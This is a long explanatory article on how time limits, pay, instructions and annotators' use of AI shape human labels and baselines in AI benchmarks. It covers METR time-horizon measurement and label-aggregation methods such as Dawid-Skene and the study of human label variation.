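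Bott and Noveck had also found that people took longer to answer correctly when told to use the "not all" reading. That reading makes the elephant sentence false, so the delay may have occurred because people need more time to reject a sentence than to accept it. But the delay remained when Bott and Noveck changed the task so that the correct answer required the same key with both readings.

If "true" answers increase under a short time limit, more people may be taking "some" to mean "at least some", or people who are trying to apply "not all" may be running out of time and pressing the wrong key. The percentage of "true" answers alone can't show which happened.

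### Answering at a beep

People may also answer slowly because they choose to be careful with a difficult sentence. Bott and colleagues removed that choice by making students answer at a signal. The words of each sentence appeared one at a time, and a beep sounded at one of eight delays, from 27 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds after the last word. The students had to answer within 300 milliseconds of the beep, even if they were unsure. The researchers had trained 14 of them to read "some" as "some and possibly all" and the other 15 to read it as "some but not all".

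The researchers described how accuracy grew over time with this curve:

d′ = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))), for t greater than δ

Here d′ measures how well people distinguish true sentences from false ones, after correcting for any tendency to favor one key. A d′ of zero means they are guessing. The variable t is the time in seconds since the last word appeared. People can only guess until t reaches δ. After that, β sets how fast they improve and λ sets the level they eventually reach.

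People using "at least some" began to do better than chance after 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.39 seconds for people using "not all". They also improved more than twice as fast (β was 3.73 versus 1.66) and reached a higher level of accuracy (λ was 3.29 versus 2.68). The table shows the percentage of correct answers expected from the fitted curves for someone with no preference for either key.

| Time since the last word appeared | Using "some and possibly all" | Using "some but not all" |
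|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 79% | 59% |
| 0.9 seconds | 93% | 78% |
| 1.5 seconds | 95% | 87% |
| 2.5 seconds | 95% | 90% |

The gap was 20 points at half a second and 5 points at two and a half seconds. So people using "not all" had more difficulty even with plenty of time, but most of their disadvantage at half a second came from being slower.

Their mistakes suggest why. In the "not all" group, wrong answers to the elephant-type sentences at first became more common relative to those on the control sentences, peaked at about 0.7 seconds, and then declined. The other group showed no such rise. This is what would happen if people in the "not all" group first took the sentence to be true and only then rejected it.

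Later experiments in the same paper compared "some" with "only some" and "at least some", which state the intended meaning outright. Bott and colleagues concluded that readers take longer when they have to supply "not all" themselves, and that the complexity of the meaning doesn't explain the delay.

The curves also help interpret the ambiguous 2004 result. At 0.9 seconds, people who were trying to use "not all" were still well below their eventual accuracy. Some of the extra "true" answers under the 900-millisecond limit may therefore have come from people who would have answered "false" with more time. The two experiments differed in language, training and timing, so the curves can't show how many.

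### A delay that fades

These results led many researchers to think that the "not all" reading always takes effort. Noveck himself later found evidence against this. In *Slowdowns in scalar implicature processing*, Ronderos and Noveck (2023) ran a version of the task online and tracked people's speed over a session. "Not all" answers were slow at first, but by the end they took about as long as "at least some" answers to the same sentences.

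To test whether practice explains this, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they introduced the sentences as the words of a particular speaker, with a photo and a description. For some participants, the speaker changed after five of the elephant-type sentences, and their "not all" answers became slower again on the sixth. Practice can't easily account for that, because the task hadn't changed. Ronderos and Noveck suggest that at least part of the delay comes from working out what the speaker wants to convey. Once people have done this for one speaker, they don't need to repeat it for every sentence.

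But practice may not remove the whole delay. In the beep experiment, students had judged about 110 elephant-type sentences before the test began, and those using "not all" were still slower. That experiment gave them no speaker to think about, and it measured accuracy at fixed moments instead of response time, so the two results may concern different parts of the process.

Other sentences in the same task can also affect the delay. In *Some inferences still take time*, Huang and Snedeker tried to explain why two eye-tracking studies disagreed. In both, people heard a description such as "the girl that has some of the socks" while looking at a picture. One girl had two of the four socks and another had all three soccer balls, so people who took "some" to mean "not all" could identify the right girl before hearing "socks". People took about 800 milliseconds from the start of "some" to favour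 the girl with the socks in Huang and Snedeker's earlier study, and about 200 in the other.

Unlike the other study, the earlier one had sometimes described the girls with numbers, as in "two of the socks", and new experiments confirmed that this mattered. People used the "not all" reading quickly when they could predict that a girl with part of a set would be called "the girl with some of" it, and more slowly when numbers were also possible. Shortening "some of" to "summa" made no reliable difference.

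So the "not all" reading often takes extra effort, but apparently not always. Khorsheed and colleagues describe the extra effort as a finding that has held up across many methods and languages, but say that researchers still dispute its cause. The same time limit could therefore have different effects within one dataset. It might discourage "not all" readings at the start of a session, or when the text switches to a new speaker, and make little difference in between.

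### When more time improves labels

More time should usually improve labels when a question has one correct answer that people can see, such as whether a photo contains a cyclist. For the elephant sentence, the effect of more time depends on how the answer key defines "some". If it means "at least some", the correct answer is "true", and annotators will tend to match the key more often under a short time limit. If it means "some but not all", they will tend to do better with more time.

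Agreement between annotators is not a reliable guide to label quality either. In the image task, people were more accurate and more likely to agree when they had more time and got the question earlier. But suppose that 70% of hurried annotators answer "true" to the elephant sentence and 50% of unhurried ones do. Two hurried annotators would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and two unhurried ones only 50%. A designer who judged the labels by agreement would prefer the hurried annotators' labels, even though the extra time had only led some people to a different, legitimate reading.

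The right amount of time therefore depends on what the labels are for. Quick answers are better evidence of how people understand a headline as they scroll past it, but a short time limit would distort labels meant to show what careful readers take a contract to mean.

Designers can test how a time limit affects their own task by giving a sample of items, along with control items, to similar people under a short limit and a long one. If answers to the controls change, the short limit is stopping people from seeing or working out something they need. If only the answers to ambiguous items change, the limit is probably affecting how people read them. In the beep experiment, however, people needed longer to apply "not all" than "at least some" to the same sentence, so some apparent changes of reading could still be slips. To check for this, designers could tell another group which reading to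 use and count their mistakes under the same short limit.

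## Labels collected with no time limit

Most labelling jobs have no time limit, so each annotator decides when to stop. They may stop because they are sure of the answer, but they may also be bored, think the pay doesn't justify another minute, or assume that the researcher wants a first impression. Removing a time limit therefore doesn't reveal the best answer a person can give. The *HumanVQA* experiment suggests this too, since people in it chose to look only briefly.

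### Answers that are good enough

Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys*, called this behaviour satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. It means settling for a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one. In Krosnick's account, a careful respondent works out what the question means, searches their memory, forms a judgement and reports it. Someone who satisfices mildly follows the same steps less thoroughly, and may take the first option that seems acceptable. Someone who satisfices strongly skips the search and the judgement, and may say "don't know" or pick at random. People satisfice more when a question is hard, when they aren't good at answering such questions, and when they don't care much about the result.

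Likely signs of satisficing include very fast answers, long runs of the same label, and a preference for whichever option comes first. None is conclusive, because an expert may be fast, and someone who marks every sentence like "Some elephants are mammals" as true may read "some" as "at least some". Control items catch people who press keys at random, but they often miss milder satisficing. For example, an annotator who ignores the word "some" and only checks what kind of animal an elephant is will still correctly reject "Some elephants are insects".

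People can also infer from how they are paid what kind of effort the researcher wants. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), participants played a card game with a partner for $12 an hour plus a bonus of up to $2. The bonus depended equally on speed and accuracy, each measured against the other participants. A participant who was one standard deviation faster than average could make one standard deviation more errors and have the same chance of a bonus as an average participant. That may suit a study of how people use their time, but on a labelling job it would reward people for giving up accuracy to work faster.

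### What workers do at a given pay rate

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people solve the puzzles in ARC, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers recruited 1,729 workers on Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five puzzles, with three attempts at each. Individual puzzles had no time limit, but the whole session was limited to 90 minutes. On average, people solved 76.2% of the puzzles in ARC's training set and 64.2% of those in its harder evaluation set.

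Workers received $10 whatever they scored. They could earn another $1 if they had solved a puzzle that the researchers picked at random and had described their solution adequately. With five puzzles, solving one more was worth about 20 cents on average. A session on the harder set took about 29 minutes, so the flat fee came to about 35 cents a minute. A worker who could earn the same rate elsewhere would therefore make more from one minute of other work than from solving another puzzle. Many people evidently tried harder than the bonus alone would justify, since a third of those who got the harder set solved every puzzle they attempted.

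Others may have given up. The software let workers move on only after a correct answer or three wrong ones. About 9% of wrong answers on the harder set were copies of a grid already on the screen. Some workers who submitted a copy may have believed it was correct, but copying is also an easy way to use up an attempt. Early in the study, about 8% of wrong second and third attempts repeated an answer the worker knew was wrong, and LeGris and colleagues then changed the software to prevent this.

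People could also leave, and on the harder set, 242 of 946 participants didn't finish. If they had failed every puzzle they skipped, the average would be 55.9%, and if they had solved every one, it would be 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range shows how much the average could change if it included the work people chose not to do.

They conclude that their averages reflect how a paid online worker "will typically do at the given pay rate", and that different pay or time pressure could change those averages. They contrast this performance with competence, or what people can do in principle. As evidence of competence, they report that 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person.

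The 98.8% figure doesn't measure any one person's ability either, because about ten people tried each puzzle and only one had to solve it. If each had a 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A typical worker making a full effort would probably score somewhere between the average and 98.8%, but the experiment doesn't show where.

### Annotators who use AI

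Without a time limit, annotators also have time to ask an AI model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on a summarizing task had done so. They based this on keystroke records and a classifier that tries to recognise text written by a model. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 2025), 34% of respondents from an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions.

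These percentages don't measure how many labels come from AI. Both concern writing, which takes more effort than choosing among three labels, so annotators who only choose labels have less reason to use AI. But their use of AI would be harder to detect, because a label contains no text for a classifier to examine. Attention checks may not help much, because Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of them.

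Self-reports probably miss people who don't want to admit using AI, and estimates from a classifier depend on its error rates. Let p be the share of annotators who used AI, s the share of those users whom the classifier catches, and f the share of other annotators whom it wrongly flags:

share flagged = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose the classifier flags 30% of annotators and catches 80% of users (s = 80%). If it never flags anyone wrongly (f = 0), p is 38%. If it wrongly flags 10% of the others, p is 29%, and if it wrongly flags 20%, p is 17%. Researchers can estimate f from text written before chatbots were common. Estimating s is harder because people may edit a model's answer or use it only for ideas.

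Researchers can watch a small group of experts more closely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with biologists who had programming experience on biology tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot. The researchers told the biologists not to use AI, took screenshots through the hiring platform Upwork, and compared the submissions with answers from models. These checks should catch someone who pastes in a complete answer, but they could easily miss someone who uses a phone to ask an AI for a hint.

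Annotators' use of AI can affect the answer key as well as the human baseline. If annotators copy their labels from a model, the key contains that model's answers, and similar models will score well partly because they make the same mistakes.

### Instructions for tasks that take hours

The decision to stop matters more on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on software tasks and uses the results to measure models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined several sets of tasks, including HCAST, whose tasks range from one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, which has seven machine learning problems. The people they timed were mostly professionals with about five years of experience, but their instructions differed. The table compares these two sets with ABC-Bench.

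| | HCAST | RE-Bench | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a target score | Get the highest score possible | Complete the task |
| Time | As little as possible | Eight hours | At most five hours |
| Pay | Bonuses for success and speed | Similar to HCAST | $200 per finished task |
| AI tools | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Human result | Time taken by those who succeeded | Average score after seven to nine hours | Average score |

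On HCAST, people have no reason to improve their solution once they reach the target, so the time they took is informative but their score isn't. The score matters on RE-Bench because people had a fixed amount of time. Kwa and colleagues rate every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and count a model as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for about that long.

Kwa and colleagues write that the HCAST bonuses gave contractors an incentive to guess quickly or give up early, because they could expect to earn more on another task. Contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task, but their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. The researchers think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. Taken literally, it would mean that OpenAI's o3, which reached 50% on tasks of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in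 2025.

The biologists in ABC-Bench apparently didn't finish early, although its flat fee should also have encouraged them to. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored submissions and two that the researchers excluded as incomplete. That is almost five hours each, so many of the biologists probably reached the five-hour limit. Their average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median biologist on all three. This is good evidence that the models outperform experts who have five hours and no AI, but weaker evidence about experts who have a week.

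Kwa and colleagues warn that access to AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. The size of this effect depends on the tools. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot used only one task, but if a newer assistant makes this much difference, a baseline that allows AI tools will soon be out of date.

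### Times from successful attempts only

METR's main measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting this curve:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long people take on the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task where t equals h.

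For HCAST, the human time t comes only from successful attempts, which were 286 of about 460. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because they would have needed far more attempts to work out how success depends on time, and partly because they thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. *Think Fast* (2026) also took its human times only from successful attempts, which were 495 of 733.

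Averaging only the times of people who finish a task can make it look shorter than it is. Suppose that five people would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task, and that anyone still working after three hours gives up. METR averages times with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For all five people, the geometric mean is 4 hours. For the two who finish, it is 1.4 hours. A model that completes the task gets credit for a 1.4-hour task instead of a 4-hour one.

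The problem is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect their method to underestimate models' abilities, and perhaps how fast those abilities are improving. But the bias depends on why people fail. A wrong guess after ten minutes isn't evidence that the task takes longer than the successful attempts suggest, so leaving it out may do no harm. A lucky guess, however, counts as a fast success. The totals from *Think Fast* don't show how many of its 238 failures were people who ran out of patience and how many were careless guesses.

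ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR's figure, every model's horizon is also 40% longer, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error varied with task length. This could happen if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

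Another bias works in the opposite direction, because people who know a project well can be much faster than the contractors METR times. On problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. In one case, they needed 81 minutes for a fix that took a maintainer five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its figures probably overestimate how long experts take, and compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers.

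In METR's latest results, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The evidence for rapid growth is strong, since errors in the human times could produce it only if they varied a lot with task length. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference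 between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could really have one of about 4 or 23 hours.

Some of METR's new tasks depend on judgement, and a time horizon is harder to define for those because there is no automatic check for success. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

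### What logged time can show

Software can record when an annotator opened an item and when they answered it, but not what they were doing in between. LeGris and colleagues estimated thinking time by adding up the gaps of more than five seconds between a worker's clicks, after correcting for time spent writing. By this measure, people who solved a puzzle spent 1 minute 6 seconds thinking per attempt on the easier set and 1 minute 37 seconds on the harder one. In the card-game study, by contrast, researchers excluded a participant who had hesitated for more than a minute because they took the pause as a sign of inattention.

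Both choices are reasonable in context. The card-game researchers looked only at cards played after the partner had finished, when players presumably had little left to decide, whereas an ARC puzzle gives people plenty to think about. But if a worker spends a minute reading messages during a puzzle, the recorded thinking time includes that minute. It may also include time a worker spends asking an AI model for the answer.

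Slower answers can be less accurate than faster ones. In *DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026), three people watched the start of simulated videos and chose the image that showed what happened later. On questions about the moment just after a collision, their median time was 39.9 seconds and their majority answer was right 58.3% of the time. On questions about a fixed time ahead, they took 15.8 seconds and were right 83.3% of the time. The sample was small, with 59 items, but the pattern matches H-ARC, where people spent longer on harder puzzles and solved fewer of them. People slow down when they find something difficult, so this pattern can appear even if extra time helps on each item. Measuring the benefit of time requires testing the same items with different time limits, as *HumanVQA* did.

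Kwa and colleagues watched 50 screen recordings, which provide more detail than timestamps. They found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A ten-minute task may therefore involve less than three minutes of solving the problem. This may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

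### What evaluators should disclose

Many reports leave out the conditions behind a human score, as the audit of visual benchmarks in *HumanVQA* found. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed with 23 experts. If an evaluation has a human baseline, its report should:

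- describe the people who took the test and how the evaluators recruited them
- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the model's
- describe how the evaluators elicited that performance

If there is no human baseline, the report should say why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison.

Time limits, pay, instructions and rules about AI all affect how well people perform, so they belong under the third item. For a test without a time limit, it would also help to know how long people spent, how many gave up, and whether the published figures include those who did. ABC-Bench reports most of this, so a reader can work out that its biologists used almost all of their five hours.

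McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A report could meet the standard while describing a baseline from tired, low-paid people. Readers would then at least know not to treat the score as the best that people can do.

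## What agreement among annotators can and cannot show

Even designers who know how their annotators worked have to turn several labels per item into one official answer. They usually judge the result by how often the annotators agreed. This makes sense if annotators who agree are probably right, which depends on why they agree.

### Combining several labels into one

The simplest rule for resolving disagreement is a majority vote, which counts every annotator equally, however careful they are. Another is adjudication, in which an expert or a discussion settles the disputed items. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees regarded experts as the gold standard but could seldom afford them. Several also believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but gave each a single label anyway because their next task required one.

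*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual practice in computational linguistics. Two or more annotators label a sample, the team revises the guidelines until the annotators agree often enough, and then a single annotator labels each item in the full dataset. The team therefore relies on agreement in the sample as evidence for labels that nobody else checked. The paper notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether the sample is representative.

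### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to give better annotators more weight without knowing the right answers. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. Their method estimates each doctor's error rates and the most likely true answers together, since each could be worked out if the other were known.

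The model has two sets of quantities besides the true labels. One is π(k), the share of items whose true label is k. The other is θⱼ(k, l), the probability that annotator j answers l when the truth is k. These probabilities form a separate table for each annotator, so the model can represent someone who misses many hateful posts but almost never calls a harmless post hateful. The estimation works as follows:

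1. Make a first guess at each item's true label from the votes. A post with two votes for "hateful" and one for "not hateful" counts as two thirds hateful.
2. Treat these guesses as fractional counts and estimate π and θ from them. For instance, θⱼ(hateful, not hateful) is the number of hateful posts that annotator j marked "not hateful", divided by the number of hateful posts that j labelled.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label, given the labels y₁, y₂ and so on that the item received:

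   P(k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 3 for an item with two possible labels. Label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two annotators chose label 1, and the third chose label 2.

| | If the truth is label 1 | If the truth is label 2 |
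|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that annotator A answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that annotator B answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that annotator C answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives label 1 a probability of 11% and label 2 a probability of 89%, so the model favors label 2 even though most of the annotators chose label 1. This is partly because label 2 is more common, but label 2 would still have a probability of 66% if both labels were equally common, because C is much more reliable than A or B.

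*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) uses a simulation to compare Dawid-Skene with majority vote. Two of the twelve simulated annotators are adversarial, and the annotators miss true positives more often than they raise false alarms. With three labels per item, majority vote recovers 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid-Skene recovers 88.1%. In a version with no adversarial annotators and the same error rate for both categories, Dawid-Skene's advantage falls to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The simulated errors depend only on the annotator and the true label, as Dawid-Skene assumes, so real gains may be smaller.

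The method can't always distinguish good annotators from bad ones. With two labels, reversing every true label and every annotator's error table leaves the fit unchanged, just as swapping q and e for their opposites did with the elephant sentence. Starting from the majority's votes normally leads to the solution in which the majority is right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't separate "the truth from the lies".

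### When annotators share a mistake

Step 3 multiplies the annotators' probabilities together, which is valid only if annotators err independently given the true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, states this assumption formally. Under it, knowing that one annotator missed a hateful post doesn't change the probability that another missed it too.

Suppose each item has two options and each annotator is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The majority of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time.

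If all the annotators misread the same 20% of items in the same way and get everything else right, each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on every item and the key is right on only 80%. The middle row of the table shows a mixed case where everyone misreads the same 10% of items and makes independent errors on the rest, and each annotator is again right 80% of the time.

| Items that everyone misreads | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
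|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 82% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Of these three groups, the one whose annotators agree most produces the worst answer key, so a designer who chose a group by agreement would choose the wrong one. Hiring more annotators from the same group wouldn't help.

Dawid-Skene wouldn't help in the last row either. The annotators never disagree, so the best fit to their labels is an estimate that nobody makes mistakes, and the wrong labels get a probability close to 100%. A shared misreading also violates the assumption in Nakamura's correction method that errors don't depend on an item's content. Difficult items can have the same effect. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project on finding names in text in which several annotators missed the same hard-to-identify names.

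A milder dependence can also flip a label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and their prompts. Dawid-Skene counts the votes of those two as separate evidence. Suppose two such judges are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, a third is right 85% of the time, and both labels are equally common. The pair votes for A and the third judge for B. Treating the votes as independent gives A a probability of 74% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 against 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.85). But because the pair always agrees, the second vote adds no evidence. Counting the pair's vote once, with the same correct error rates, gives A 41% and B 59%.

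Adding a measure of difficulty doesn't account for misreadings that annotators share. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is near zero, even a very able annotator is right only about half the time. This accounts for items on which everyone has to guess, but it still treats the guesses as independent, whereas people who share a misreading all give the same wrong answer.

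Like high agreement, low agreement does not settle whether the labels are correct. Suppose that one of two labels is correct for 95% of items and annotators are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators would agree on 82% of items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.25. A majority vote of three would still be right on 97% of items. The low kappa does reflect a real weakness, since about a third of the items given the rare label by majority vote would be mislabeled. Whether that matters depends on whether the benchmark is mainly about the rare label, as a test for hate speech would be.

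### Disagreement that is not error

The calculations so far assume that every item has one true label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) rejects this assumption for many tasks. She uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that differing labels can't all be right, and she thinks they can.

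In one of Plank's examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator has to label the answer as yes or no, but it could mean "no, I'm angry" or "yes, it's only my agent". A majority vote would record one of these readings and discard the other. Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense for questions like the capital of Italy. For other questions, she urges designers to publish every annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the dataset.

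If variation were only noise around one true answer, more labels would reveal that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used their slider task to test whether variation is only noise, collecting 50 judgements on each of 500 sentence pairs. They removed workers whose answers rarely matched anyone else's and those with too few usable judgements, leaving 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each. For each pair, they set aside ten judgements and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which represents one true answer plus noise. The second could use several bell curves if the judgements seemed to form clusters. They checked which model better predicted those ten judgements.

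The two models did equally well on most pairs. Where they differed, the model with several clusters usually did better, so the clusters also appeared in judgements it had not been fitted to. According to Plank, at least 20% of pairs show plausible variation.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each item in the ChaosNLI dataset, which includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original votes had supported the official label. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These were the most contested items, and the changes amount to 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MultiNLI development set.

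Much of this could be sampling error in the original votes. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, five randomly chosen people will produce a majority for the less popular label 32% of the time. Such a change is a reason to collect more labels, not evidence of legitimate variation. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the five original votes were for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were for neutral, which points to a fairly clear answer.

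Other pairs remained split. In one, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the second says that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. A unanimous vote of five also doesn't guarantee that a hundred people would agree. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original votes matched. Some variation remained, though much less than on the contested pairs.

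Carelessness probably does not explain most of the splits. Workers first had to label five easy items correctly, and about 40% failed. Those who passed got more easy items during training and later mixed in with the real work, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. But the software told workers the correct label whenever they missed an easy item, which may have taught some of them a common standard. Untrained people might vary more than these workers did.

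The dataset is still in use. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares the probabilities models give each label with the share of people who chose it.

These experiments show that many splits are reproducible, but not that they are legitimate. A misreading shared by a third of people would form a cluster in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data and reappear in the judgements they held out. It would also pass ChaosNLI's check on easy items if it affected only harder ones. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out a related circularity in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. Researchers take variation as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. To establish that a split is legitimate, someone has to judge whether each competing label is defensible, as one can in the parachute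 example.

### Chew and colleagues' two models

Chew and colleagues try to make the choice between one truth and several less dependent on intuition. Their first model is the sum described earlier. For item j, annotator i and occasion t, it is:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μ is the truth, β the item's difficulty, ρ the annotator's lasting tendencies and σ momentary noise. Labels such as "neutral" can't be added up, so in practice the sum determines the probability of a correct label:

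P(correct) = Φ(μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability. In the version Chew and colleagues use for their analysis, a sum of 2 gives 88%, 0 gives 50% and −2 gives 12%. The same difficulty can therefore affect annotators differently. An item that lowers the sum by 2 takes one annotator from 88% to 50% and another from 50% to 12%.

The second model gives each annotator a separate truth:

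μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δ, is the lasting difference between how annotator i understands item j and how people in general understand it. Chew and colleagues illustrate it with the remark "You're being ridiculous". One annotator calls the remark offensive both times they see it, and another says both times that it isn't, because they differ in how harsh a remark must be to count as offensive. Annotators can still make errors in this model. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive may regularly miss it in "Whatever you say, boss", and so give a label that doesn't match their own standard.

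δ represents a different reading and σ represents a slip, so the distinction between them matters most for inferring annotators' intentions. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it requires repeated labels from the same person.

### Results on VariErr

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr dataset in three analyses. Four people had labelled 500 pairs for the dataset, written reasons for their labels, and later judged everyone's reasons.

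The first analysis assumed that each item had one true label, the one whose reasons the judges accepted most often. The researchers called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on unambiguous ones. For a typical annotator, the published estimates imply that about 6% of labels on unambiguous items and 35% on ambiguous ones differed. But items defined as ambiguous in this way almost have to contain more labels that differ from the consensus, so the result is weak evidence about the cause.

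The second analysis used each annotator's own standard, counting a label as an error if the annotator later rejected the reason for it. Error rates differed widely between annotators, but the differences between items almost disappeared. The odds that annotators rejected their own labels were also about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators found their own answers coherent even when others disagreed.

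An annotator could reject many of their own reasons because they labelled carelessly or judged strictly. The third analysis separates these two explanations because it covers every judgement of every reason. The table shows how much each factor contributed to whether a judge accepted a reason, calculated from the four published variances.

| Source of the variation | Variance | Share of the four |
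|---|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 | 49% |
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 | 1% |

Judgments of a reason depended a great deal on who judged it and hardly at all on who wrote it. The large differences in the second analysis therefore probably reflect how strictly people judged more than how they labelled.

Chew and colleagues propose that one shared truth is plausible if items account for far more variation than anything else, and that separate truths are plausible if writers and pairings account for far more than items. In VariErr, items accounted for four times as much variation as pairings, but the judge was the largest factor, so neither condition is met. Chew and colleagues still conclude that separate truths describe the data better, partly because some pairs of people consistently accepted each other's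 reasons.

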